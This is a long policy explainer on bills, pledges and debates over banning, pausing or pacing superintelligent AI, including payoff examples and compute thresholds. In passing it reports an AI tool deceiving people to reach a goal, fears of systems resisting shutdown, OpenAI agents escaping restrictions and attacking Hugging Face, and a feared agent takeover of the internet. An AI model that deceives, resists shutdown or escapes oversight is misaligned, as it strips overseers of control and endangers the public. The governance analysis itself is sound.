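If the ability to deceive people were enough for a ban, the bill would permanently outlaw many of the models that its sponsors say they only want to pause. AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute have already disclosed a case in which an AI tool used deception to reach its goal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

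The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. For a model on a company's servers, this would presumably mean deleting every copy of its parameters. Officials could do that if they caught the system during development. If a finished superintelligence could resist shutdown, as Browne and Stop AI expect, it would be too late to destroy it. The power may mainly serve to deter investors, who would lose everything they had put into an illegal system.

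The penalties are meant to deter. The maximum is 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies face dissolution, and attempts to get around the ban or the pause count as violations. By comparison, Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill, in the text on Congress.wiki, would fine anyone who deployed an advanced system without meeting the bill's disclosure requirements at least $1 million a day. That minimum comes to $365 million a year, which a leading AI company could afford.

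The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, coordinating with allies and using tools such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on this. The domestic ban and pause would take effect even without an agreement, and Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry and elsewhere had objected to that.

### Support and prospects

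The sponsors say the bill holds companies to their own promises. Their press release quotes Meta as saying it would "stop development", and OpenAI as saying it would "halt further development", if their systems advanced beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. These promises support the bill's pause better than its permanent ban, since the companies promised to stop only until they had adequate safeguards.

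Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. He called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which does not necessarily mean permanently.

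Some people who share the sponsors' fears withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Presidents Trump and Xi. Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States would keep its lead over China.

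Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass because the president opposed it and Republicans controlled Congress. The bill did not yet have a number when its sponsors released it. It will lapse if Congress has not passed it by the end of the current session on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will almost certainly have to reintroduce it, which would give them another chance to settle the definition.

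### Would the bill already cover today's models?

In September, OpenAI's president thought GPT-6 Astra might qualify as AGI, and the strongest models of December 2026 are better. They write software and prove mathematical theorems better than nearly everyone alive, and they can do much of the work of many desk jobs. They are less dependable on long, unsupervised projects. Their weakness with physical work doesn't count, because the bill measures only cognitive performance.

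Whether AI systems "match or exceed" human performance depends on which humans a court compares them with. GPT-4 could already outscore an average adult on exams in dozens of subjects. Today's best models also match competent professionals in many fields, though not the best person in every field. FLI's 2025 statement avoids some of this ambiguity by describing superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms *all* humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The September summary has no such phrase, and its ordinary meaning probably covers the strongest models now on sale.

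That would defeat the sponsors' plan to ban superintelligence but only pause advanced AI. On this reading, the leading advanced systems would already count as superintelligent, and the department would have to destroy them. The summary's clause about easy modification makes the problem worse, because a customer could connect an apparently legal model to better tools and show that it had been illegal when the company sold it.

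The narrower text of 23 September helps, because a defence lawyer could point to many kinds of judgement and long-term work in which people still do better, and would probably win today. But somebody has to count to apply "most domains or tasks". Suppose officials list 20 domains and a model beats people in nine, including mathematics, so it is legal. If they split mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, the model beats people in 11 of 22, exactly half, and one more such split makes it illegal without any change in what it can do. Counting tasks instead of domains could give a different result, and a prosecutor might be able to choose between the two because the text says "or".

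### Definitions by power and by intent

Some drafters define superintelligence by the damage it could do rather than by comparing AI with people. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the United Kingdom, covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the authorities, including the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in Parliament in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law. Sobel has also backed an amendment, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that defines superintelligence by its ability to compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

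Defining banned systems by their power keeps a ban close to what campaigners fear. The ban would not cover a system that is brilliant at mathematics but could not threaten anyone. It could cover a system that is worse than people at most things but good enough at hacking to cripple vital services while evading the police.

Power is hard to assess because it depends on circumstances as well as on the model. The same system is more dangerous with access to the internet and a bank account than on an isolated computer, and less dangerous once governments have repaired their own software. Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat an army. In July, OpenAI's agents coordinated and escaped a company's restrictions, but that is far from showing that they could overpower a state.

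ControlAI therefore adds offences based on what developers are trying to do. Under the draft, intentionally working to develop superintelligence is a crime even if the work fails, and good intentions are no defence. Prosecutors could use a company's business plans and public statements as evidence. Because a company could simply stop calling its goal superintelligence, the draft also covers people who recklessly disregard the risk of developing it.

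To make recklessness easier to prove, the draft lists "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. An AI system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction. If a developer's work materially improves such a skill, the court presumes a substantial risk. The prosecution must still show that the developer failed to consider the risk properly, or carried on when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped.

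The draft separately bans automated AI research, with a maximum penalty of life in prison, the same as for building superintelligence. The offence applies when AI systems shape the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. A company might stay within the law by having an employee approve each stage, and a court would have to decide whether that approval was meaningful.

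| Definition | What it measures | Does it cover the best models of December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | Ability at GPT-4's level or above | Yes, and many older ones |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September summary | Matching people across a broad range of tasks | Probably |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September text | Beating people in most domains or tasks | Arguably, but probably not |
| Sanders and Casar, other limb | Ability to destroy or disempower humanity | Probably not |
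| ControlAI's UK draft | Ability to defeat the state and seriously damage its security | Probably not, though further work on them could be a crime |

### Is the target too vague to prohibit?

Gizmodo calls superintelligence a "nebulous term" without a clear definition, which gives critics of a ban grounds for a strong legal objection. American courts strike down criminal laws that do not give ordinary people fair notice of what is illegal, or that leave too much to the prosecutor's discretion. A researcher facing 20 years in prison ought to be able to tell beforehand which experiment would be a crime, but even an honest developer may not know what a model can do until training is over. A vague ban could deter people from harmless work without stopping a company that has good lawyers and is willing to take the risk.

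Campaigners can reply that other laws prohibit dangerous conduct without measuring it exactly, and remain in force despite borderline cases. Britain bans dangerous driving, which it defines by comparison with a competent and careful driver. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, in a quantity that fits that purpose, so the treaty doesn't need a complete list of poisons.

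The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a ban on superintelligence has to work before the first example exists. Courts have seen thousands of dangerous drivers, and chemists know what nerve gas does, but judges applying this ban would have to rely on forecasts by experts who disagree. A definition based on performance or power is therefore a poor guide for a company deciding whether to begin a training run.

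One way to reduce the problem is to combine a general offence with specific rules, as traffic law does with dangerous driving and speed limits. Drivers can read the limit on a sign, but they can still commit dangerous driving below it. ControlAI's draft works somewhat like this. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions for developers, such as filtering out training data likely to improve a precursor skill, and reassess them at least every six months. Ignoring the precautions would normally be enough to prove recklessness if the lapse was closely connected with the risk. The Sanders-Casar bill also has a fixed threshold, 10²⁵ operations, but uses it only for the pause. A company can calculate in advance whether it will cross that threshold, but for the permanent ban, which carries the worst consequences, it would have to guess how a court will compare its model with human beings.

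## "Pause if the others pause": commitments asked of AI companies

Some activists have asked the heads of AI companies to promise publicly that they will pause if all their rivals do too, because a chief executive can make a promise in an afternoon, while laws and treaties take years to pass. The promise wouldn't require any company to pause first.

### What the activists asked and what the companies answered

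In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind in London, as The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported. Trazzi asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to state publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same.

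In March 2026, Trazzi's group made the same demand of three more companies. In its invitation to a march through San Francisco, Stop the AI Race (2026) asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI to commit to pausing "if every other lab does the same". By July the condition was stricter. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) records that the other labs had to pause "credibly", and Trazzi's own announcement also made the pause conditional on China stopping.

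"Does the same" is ambiguous. If company A promises to pause once B has paused, and B promises to pause once A has, both can keep their promises without ever pausing. A commenter on *You should come to The AI Protest*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested a reading that avoids this. Each lab would promise to stop once every major lab had *committed to the same policy*, so the pause would start when the last lab committed. Trazzi seems to have had a similar order in mind in March. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reports him saying that "once we have everyone agreeing" on the conditional pause, it could be enforced.

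The companies have given encouraging answers but have not promised to pause if the others do. According to Stop the AI Race, Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause, and Amodei said there that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. The group also points to OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing if another lab is closer to AGI. This differs from a conditional pause because the leading lab would keep going.

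Anthropic came closest in June, in *When AI builds itself*. If developers had systems for checking on one another, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Sloan thought this was the marchers' demand with a few conditions added. Trazzi objects that expecting to do something is not committing to it, and he has a point, because a company that wrongly predicts its own behaviour hasn't broken its word. Anthropic's condition also depends on verification systems that nobody has built yet, although the company says it will help build them.

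Even a firm promise might not last, because a company that makes a pledge on its website can usually withdraw it the same way. Stop the AI Race complains that in February Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous.

### A worked example with two companies

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) borrows a term from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether AI companies are in one depends on how dangerous they think the race is.

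Suppose two similar companies must each decide whether to race or pause for a year. If they make the same choice, they split the market and earn 5 points each. If only one races, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Racing also creates some risk of a disaster that would take 100 points from each company, whichever caused it. The risk is the same whether one company races or both do. A 1% risk therefore lowers each company's expected score by 1 point unless both pause, and a 4% risk lowers it by 4.

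| What happens | A's result if the risk is 1% | A's result if the risk is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5 | 5 |
| A races, B pauses | 7 | 4 |
| Both race | 4 | 1 |
| A pauses, B races | 1 | −2 |

When the risk is 1%, A should race whether B pauses (7 rather than 5) or races (4 rather than 1). B's results mirror A's, so B should race too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 4 although both would get 5 if they paused together.

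When the risk is 4%, A still wants to race if B does, since 1 is better than −2. But if B pauses, A prefers to pause too, because a lead is no longer worth the risk. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company wants to do whatever the other does, and both would rather pause together than race. In this example, the situation becomes an assurance game when the risk rises above 3%.

Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Companies in either column would refuse to stop alone, so their refusal doesn't show that they would cheat on a joint pause. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good for the racers, even from a selfish point of view. If she is right, the 4% column may be the more realistic one.

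A conditional promise is most useful in that column, where each company would want to keep it and lacks only confidence that the other will pause. A does better by pausing once it is more than 75% sure that B will pause. A clear public promise from B could plausibly raise A's confidence from, say, 50% to 80%, which would be enough for A to pause.

In the 1% column, the same promise gives A a reason to cheat. Once B has stopped, A can gain 2 points by continuing in secret. The threat that B will start again when it finds out deters A from cheating. If results build up evenly over the year, A benefits from cheating only if it can hide it for more than four months, because both companies will be racing again after B finds out. But results might not build up evenly. If AI systems are doing much of the research, a few months of secret work could give A a lead that B never overcomes, and Anthropic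 cites that prospect as the reason the incentive to defect is "enormous".

The promise has no appeal if racing makes the whole market grow enough. If two racing companies would earn 7 each before the risk, then at a 1% risk they end up with 6, which is better than the 5 they would get from pausing together. Investors may well see things this way. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is now tied to AI. The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies. A disaster would cost the rest of the world far more than it cost them, so companies that count only their own losses could prefer to race when nearly everyone else would want them to stop.

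### What a usable promise has to specify

Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause requires agreement on what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The one-sentence pledge is easy to chant because it leaves most of these questions open, but that also makes it hard to carry out.

The hardest item is probably the list of "others". Amodei's remark at Davos covered two companies, while the marchers mean every major lab in the world. A longer list makes the pause more complete but harder to start, because any company on it can block the pause. Suppose company A in the 4% column faces four rivals, any one of which could spoil the pause by racing. To be 75% sure that all four will stop, A has to be about 93% sure of each. A cynical company could also sign without expecting to pause if it knew that one of the others would never sign. The list also needs a rule for newcomers, since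 a start-up founded after the signing could otherwise race while everyone else kept their word.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge for company employees that doesn't require unanimity. Researchers would step away from work on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers at all the frontier labs made the same pledge. Companies could use a threshold too, for instance by agreeing to stop once the signatories control 90% of the chips used for frontier training. The companies that control the remaining 10% might then catch up, so the signatories would have to decide how much catching up they could accept.

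The companies also need a shared definition of pausing. A lab could stop training larger models and still improve its existing ones with further training, better software tools or more computing time per question. It could also have its AI agents design the next model and leave only the final training run for later. "Frontier model development" might cover all of this or only the final training run. If the definition is narrow, companies could end the pause with a year's worth of improvements ready to use, and the next jump in ability might be larger than any they would have made without a pause.

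Somebody has to declare that the condition has been met. If each company judges for itself whether its rivals have "credibly" paused, it can always say they haven't. An earlier version of the March invitation from Stop the AI Race mentioned independent auditors to ensure compliance, but the later version left them out. According to experts cited by Fortune, the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

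The pledge should also state when it ends. A pledge that lapses as soon as any company cheats is a strong deterrent, but a false alarm could end it. If it stays in force too long after a breach, honest companies fall behind. A workable text might bar a company from starting any training run above a stated size from the day a named auditor confirms that six listed companies have signed. It could last a year, but lapse early if a company had not corrected a breach within 30 days of the auditor's report. No chief executive has signed anything like this.

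A commitment to pause can also depend on what safety tests find, instead of on whether rivals pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that if tests find sufficiently dangerous abilities in a model, all frontier developers should pause certain research and development, not only the company that ran the test. Hassabis proposed something similar in July 2026. According to Semafor, he called for an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, and for the labs to coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light. Companies can agree to this more easily because they may hope the tests will never find anything. Because the pause might never happen, the proposal doesn't satisfy activists who think the danger is already clear.

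Critics of the conditional pledge argue that the companies will never all sign unless the US government makes them, so activists should ask chief executives to lobby for a law. PauseAI (2026) and other groups made a similar demand at a march in London in February, asking the chief executives to publicly support a pause as a first step towards binding international regulation.

### The industry's answer: pacing

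More than 1,100 employees, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed the July statement asking the US for a way to pace AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly supported the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the tools for pacing before the government got involved.

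In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

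Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk also agreed that development needed to slow down. Amodei had warned that some coordination would be legally difficult without government support, but Altman said OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

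In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, so that it never completely takes over its own development, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

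This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow down or pause if others did. A verified global pause would address the worry about authoritarian states but would still delay the benefits of AI. If Amodei thinks even a joint pause is undesirable, Anthropic fits neither column of the payoff table, and assurances about its rivals would not be enough to make it stop.

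### How pacing differs from a pause

| Question | PauseAI's pause | Amodei's pacing |
|---|---|---|
| What must stop? | Training of general models beyond GPT-4 | Nothing; capabilities grow more slowly |
| Who must act? | All countries, by treaty | Frontier companies, then democratic governments, then others |
| What triggers it? | A model's size, compute or expected capability | Evaluators now; limits once companies and governments agree |
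| What ends it? | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | No general end; each model needs adequate time and outside confirmation |
| Who checks? | An international agency | Embedded evaluators, and regulators if legislation passes |

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If they would otherwise reach those levels in a year, one extra year would halve the pace of progress. Under PauseAI's proposal, models would not reach them until somebody had shown how to make them safe.

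Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. That is a reasonable argument about laboratory work, but it leaves out verification. Anthropic wrote in June that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". Three more years to work on verification would have helped, however weak the models were.

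In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit it well.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes Amodei's view that federal law should set minimum standards that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not shield companies from liability. But Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in a company racing ahead to set an example.

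Stop the AI Race responded to the September essay by adopting its term "pacing". Trazzi announced a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a "full pacing" of frontier development in the city. In the same announcement he called this a pause, although Amodei says pacing is not a pause.

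## Should one company stop before the others?

Some campaigners think a company that is building something that might kill everyone should stop at once, even if its competitors haven't promised to do the same, and that its employees should resign. In the autumn of 2026 this demand set off a long public argument, mostly among people who fear superintelligence.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, started this debate with a post called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, which says SURA's supporters make three demands of anyone "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that a failure of alignment is a grave danger. By this definition, supporters hold that a company with this belief must stop even if it expects the race to continue without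 it. They hold that its employees should quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their employer is better than its competitors. They also hold that a country with this belief should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries carry on. Alexander adds that SURA comes with no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

Alexander and Mowshowitz both support a global pause. In Alexander's earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an opponent of pausing repeatedly objects that China would race ahead, and a supporter replies each time that China would be pausing too. The supporter concedes that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat. The dispute over SURA is about what a worried company should do while there is no agreement on a global pause.

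### Alexander's case for keeping the lead

Alexander sorts strategies into two groups. Plan A, a label he adapts from a document called *AI 2040*, covers attempts to bring about a global pause. Plan C covers everything else.

Alexander argues, in Mowshowitz's summary, that a global pause is the best option and people should work for it, but that it probably won't happen. Many of the futures that turn out well are therefore ones in which Plan C worked. Alexander concludes that people should support Plan A while preparing for Plan C, and should be wary of anything that helps Plan A by wrecking Plan C.

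Plan C needs careful companies at the front. As Vitalik Buterin describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), these companies first race to widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up. A company six months ahead can spend nearly six months on this work, but one level with its rivals would fall behind if it spent any time on it.

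If a careful company stops alone, its rivals catch up long before that moment, and one that has thought less about safety gets to superintelligence first. Resignations could do similar damage on a smaller scale, because the most worried employees leave and the company may replace them with people who worry less. Alexander thinks SURA would also lower the chance of a global pause. One possible reason is that a company that has dropped out of the race has less to offer in a negotiation.

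The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees with him. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that safety takes money and time, because a company has to monitor its training runs closely and delay them when something looks risky. It has enough of both only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, he says, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post, although Decker says his views are independent.

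The catch-up argument is strong against a long pause but weaker against a short one. Decker himself sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If he is right, a company that lost two months now would have plenty of time to catch up. It would also have less reason to pause now, and might do better to pause later, when models are more dangerous. Rivals also don't necessarily gain a full month for every month the leader stops, because some of them learn by copying the leader's methods or training on its models' output, and a leader that has stopped gives them nothing new to copy.

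### A pause the company can reverse

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked a version of the unilateral pause that is too easy to refute. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving proposes that a leading company stop capability research and announce that it has done so. The pause could cover only its frontier training runs, or smaller experiments as well. During the pause, the company would move the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, so it could keep earning money and keep its teams together. If others didn't pause in response, it would resume training.

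The company would define the pause itself, in terms of its own teams and projects. That is much easier than getting several competitors to agree on a definition. The company would also say it wanted to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition over time.

This plan avoids much of Alexander's criticism because it says what happens if the race continues. Irving notes that Alexander admits deep in his post that he is arguing against a cruder version. The right to resume also gives rivals a reason to join. Competitors can take their time winning customers from a company that has stopped for good, but if the company will resume in two months, a competitor that would prefer a joint pause to a race has to decide before then. A competitor that prefers to race will wait, but the company will at least have found that out.

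A conditional promise to pause requires nothing of a company until its rivals act, but Irving disputes that companies would agree to one more readily than to an actual pause. To keep such a promise, he argues, executives have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' behaviour and intentions, which companies rarely do. To pause alone, they only have to instruct their own staff. Activists have been asking for conditional promises since September 2025 without getting a firm one, which fits Irving's view, but no leading company has begun the kind of pause he describes either.

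His plan mostly postpones the ambiguity, because when the trial ends the executives still have to decide whether anyone has followed, and some rivals may have paused only in a narrow sense. To make its offer credible, a company would have to publish in advance what it would count as following.

### A four-month lead and a two-month trial

A simple example shows what a company could lose in such a trial. Suppose a careful company is four months ahead of its rivals and plans to use the whole lead for safety work just before its models become dangerous. It could instead pause now for two months to see whether its rivals join. If they do, they stop at the end of the two months, and everyone then pauses for another year.

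Safety work is probably more useful on later models, because they are closer to the ones that could do serious harm. Suppose a month of work on today's models is half as useful as a month on later models. All values in the table are in months of work on later models.

| What happens | Work on today's models | Work on the later models | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't pause | None | 4 months | 4 |
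| It pauses and its rivals continue | 2 months, worth 1 | 2 months | 3 |
| It pauses and its rivals follow | 14 months, worth 7 | 2 months | 9 |

The company loses 1 if its rivals continue and gains 5 if they follow, so the trial is worth it if the chance that they follow is above one in six. If the rivals might have agreed to the year's pause anyway, the trial has to *raise* the chance by that much.

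Whether one company should stop first depends on this increase. Irving's plan makes sense if a public halt by a leading company would impress its competitors and alarm governments. If Alexander is right that stopping alone makes a global pause less likely, the increase is negative and even a very short trial is a mistake. Nobody has good evidence either way, because no leading company has tried stopping alone.

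The case for a trial pause also depends on how valuable safety work is today. If a month of it now is worth only a quarter of a month later on, the company needs a 50% chance that its rivals will follow. If the two are worth the same, the company loses nothing by trying, because it has only done its safety work earlier. Amodei wrote in September that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well. He was arguing for pacing, but his remark also suggests that a company would lose less by trying a pause.

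The totals mean little without an estimate of how much safety work is needed. If three and a half months' worth is needed, the company would have succeeded without the trial pause, but fails if it pauses and nobody follows. If eight months' worth is needed, its lead was never going to be enough, and only a joint pause can help. People who think alignment is very hard therefore have little to lose by trying. This fits Alexander's observation that SURA makes more sense to people who think alignment is nearly hopeless under Plan C.

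Anthropic has already slowed down alone once, on a smaller scale. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), it delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It mainly wanted more time to protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would equal half the lead of a company three months ahead.

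The delay shows that a company can choose to give up several weeks. It was not the pause Irving has in mind, because it applied to one model and Anthropic did not use it to test whether others would follow. Amodei disclosed the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when one might expect shareholders to want speed.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. With three such models a year, the waits would total six weeks, although other research could continue during them.

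### Does stopping hurt the fallback?

Mowshowitz accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may well fail and that the world should prepare for that. He doesn't think it follows that each person or company has to prepare for both outcomes. Some people can campaign for a pause while others work on alignment inside a company.

He also doubts that stopping does much harm to Plan C. He concedes that extreme forms of SURA might, but he expects, though he is unsure, that reasonable forms would help even there. One of his reasons is that a careful company that races brings the dangerous moment closer for everyone, partly because its releases show competitors what is possible and lead them to spend more. If the company brings that moment forward by six months to gain a four-month lead, safety researchers have less time than if it had not raced.

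Anthropic's strategy is a "Race to the Top", in which it tries to get companies to compete on safety. Amodei writes that this works better when a company is ahead, but he acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. That weakens the case against stopping, since a careful company would keep some influence after losing its lead.

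Amodei explains the spread of safety practices mostly through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. A pause might attract recruits in the same way, but while a competitor can copy most safety practices easily, it would have to delay its next model to copy a pause.

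Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious that people who quit major labs and raise the alarm have an effect. The effect probably depends on their jobs. A company that loses a capability researcher slows down a little until it finds a replacement, but one that loses an alignment researcher may go just as fast with less attention to safety, so the public warning has to achieve a lot to make up for the loss. SURA, as Alexander defines it, makes no exception for alignment staff, and that is the hardest part to defend on practical grounds. Irving's plan would instead move people into alignment.

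Some supporters of SURA argue from principle rather than consequences. They think it is wrong to build something that might kill everyone, even if someone worse would otherwise build it. Mowshowitz doesn't usually reason from fixed moral rules, but he has a lot of sympathy for this one. He thinks stopping is the obvious thing to do and that anyone who wants to continue needs a very good reason.

### Is the fallback itself a race?

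Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C more than he defends SURA. He compares Plan C with an American technology entrepreneur's belligerent post about winning the AI race. He writes that Alexander's version is far more thoughtful, but that the two plans are essentially the same, because in both the good side hurries to build dangerous AI so that it has time to do good before the bad side catches up.

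He holds Alexander to a principle from Alexander's older essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Any company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, they all race. This worry has some history behind it, since OpenAI's founders were partly afraid of what Google might do with advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI over their own concerns about safety. Alexander's essays also praised "asymmetric" weapons such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, whereas a lead in AI works equally well for whoever has it.

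Amodei rejects this description of Anthropic's strategy. He writes that the Race to the Top means setting an example that others will copy, not hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is hard to ensure without hurrying.

Alexander answered Buterin in a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He repeated that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that those companies might fail to arrange one, but he saw no reason to press the better side to "unilaterally surrender" if bargaining fails. He argued that war is evil, yet nobody should ask Ukraine to give up or good people to desert its army. He would like all countries to give up their nuclear weapons together, but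 he would not want one country to do so while its enemies stay armed. He granted that none of his analogies was perfect.

Ben Pace, a writer on LessWrong, thinks these analogies leave out the main problem. In one of his own, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and another group of citizens arms itself to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the second group or arrest it too. In another analogy, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction, and a country stockpiles them so that it can threaten everyone before a worse country does.

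These analogies differ in how dangerous it would be for the better side to win. A Ukrainian victory would not endanger humanity, but a careful company's superintelligence might. Suppose a careless company's system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a global pause would cut the risk to 5%. Suppose also that a careful company will build superintelligence first if it keeps going, and that if it stops for good, the careless company will build it first unless the stop brings about the pause. If the careful company's own system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, it should stop only if it is at least 89% sure that stopping will bring about the pause. If its system has a 45% chance, it needs to be only about 11% sure.

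## How a training-compute threshold works

Someone has to decide which training runs a halt covers, whether it applies to one company or all of them. Most detailed proposals use a compute threshold for this.

### Why campaigners chose compute

Campaigners would rather limit what AI systems can do, but developers find that out only after training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as the main reason for counting FLOP, since it may be too late to contain a dangerous system once it has been trained. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), co-written by PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma, adds that tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. A compute threshold avoids both problems. Engineers choose the size of the model and the amount of training text in advance, so they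 can estimate the total compute before training begins and are unlikely to exceed the threshold by accident.

Compute also depends on scarce hardware. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI, compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, but few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Governments that wanted to track new chips could start with a few factories.

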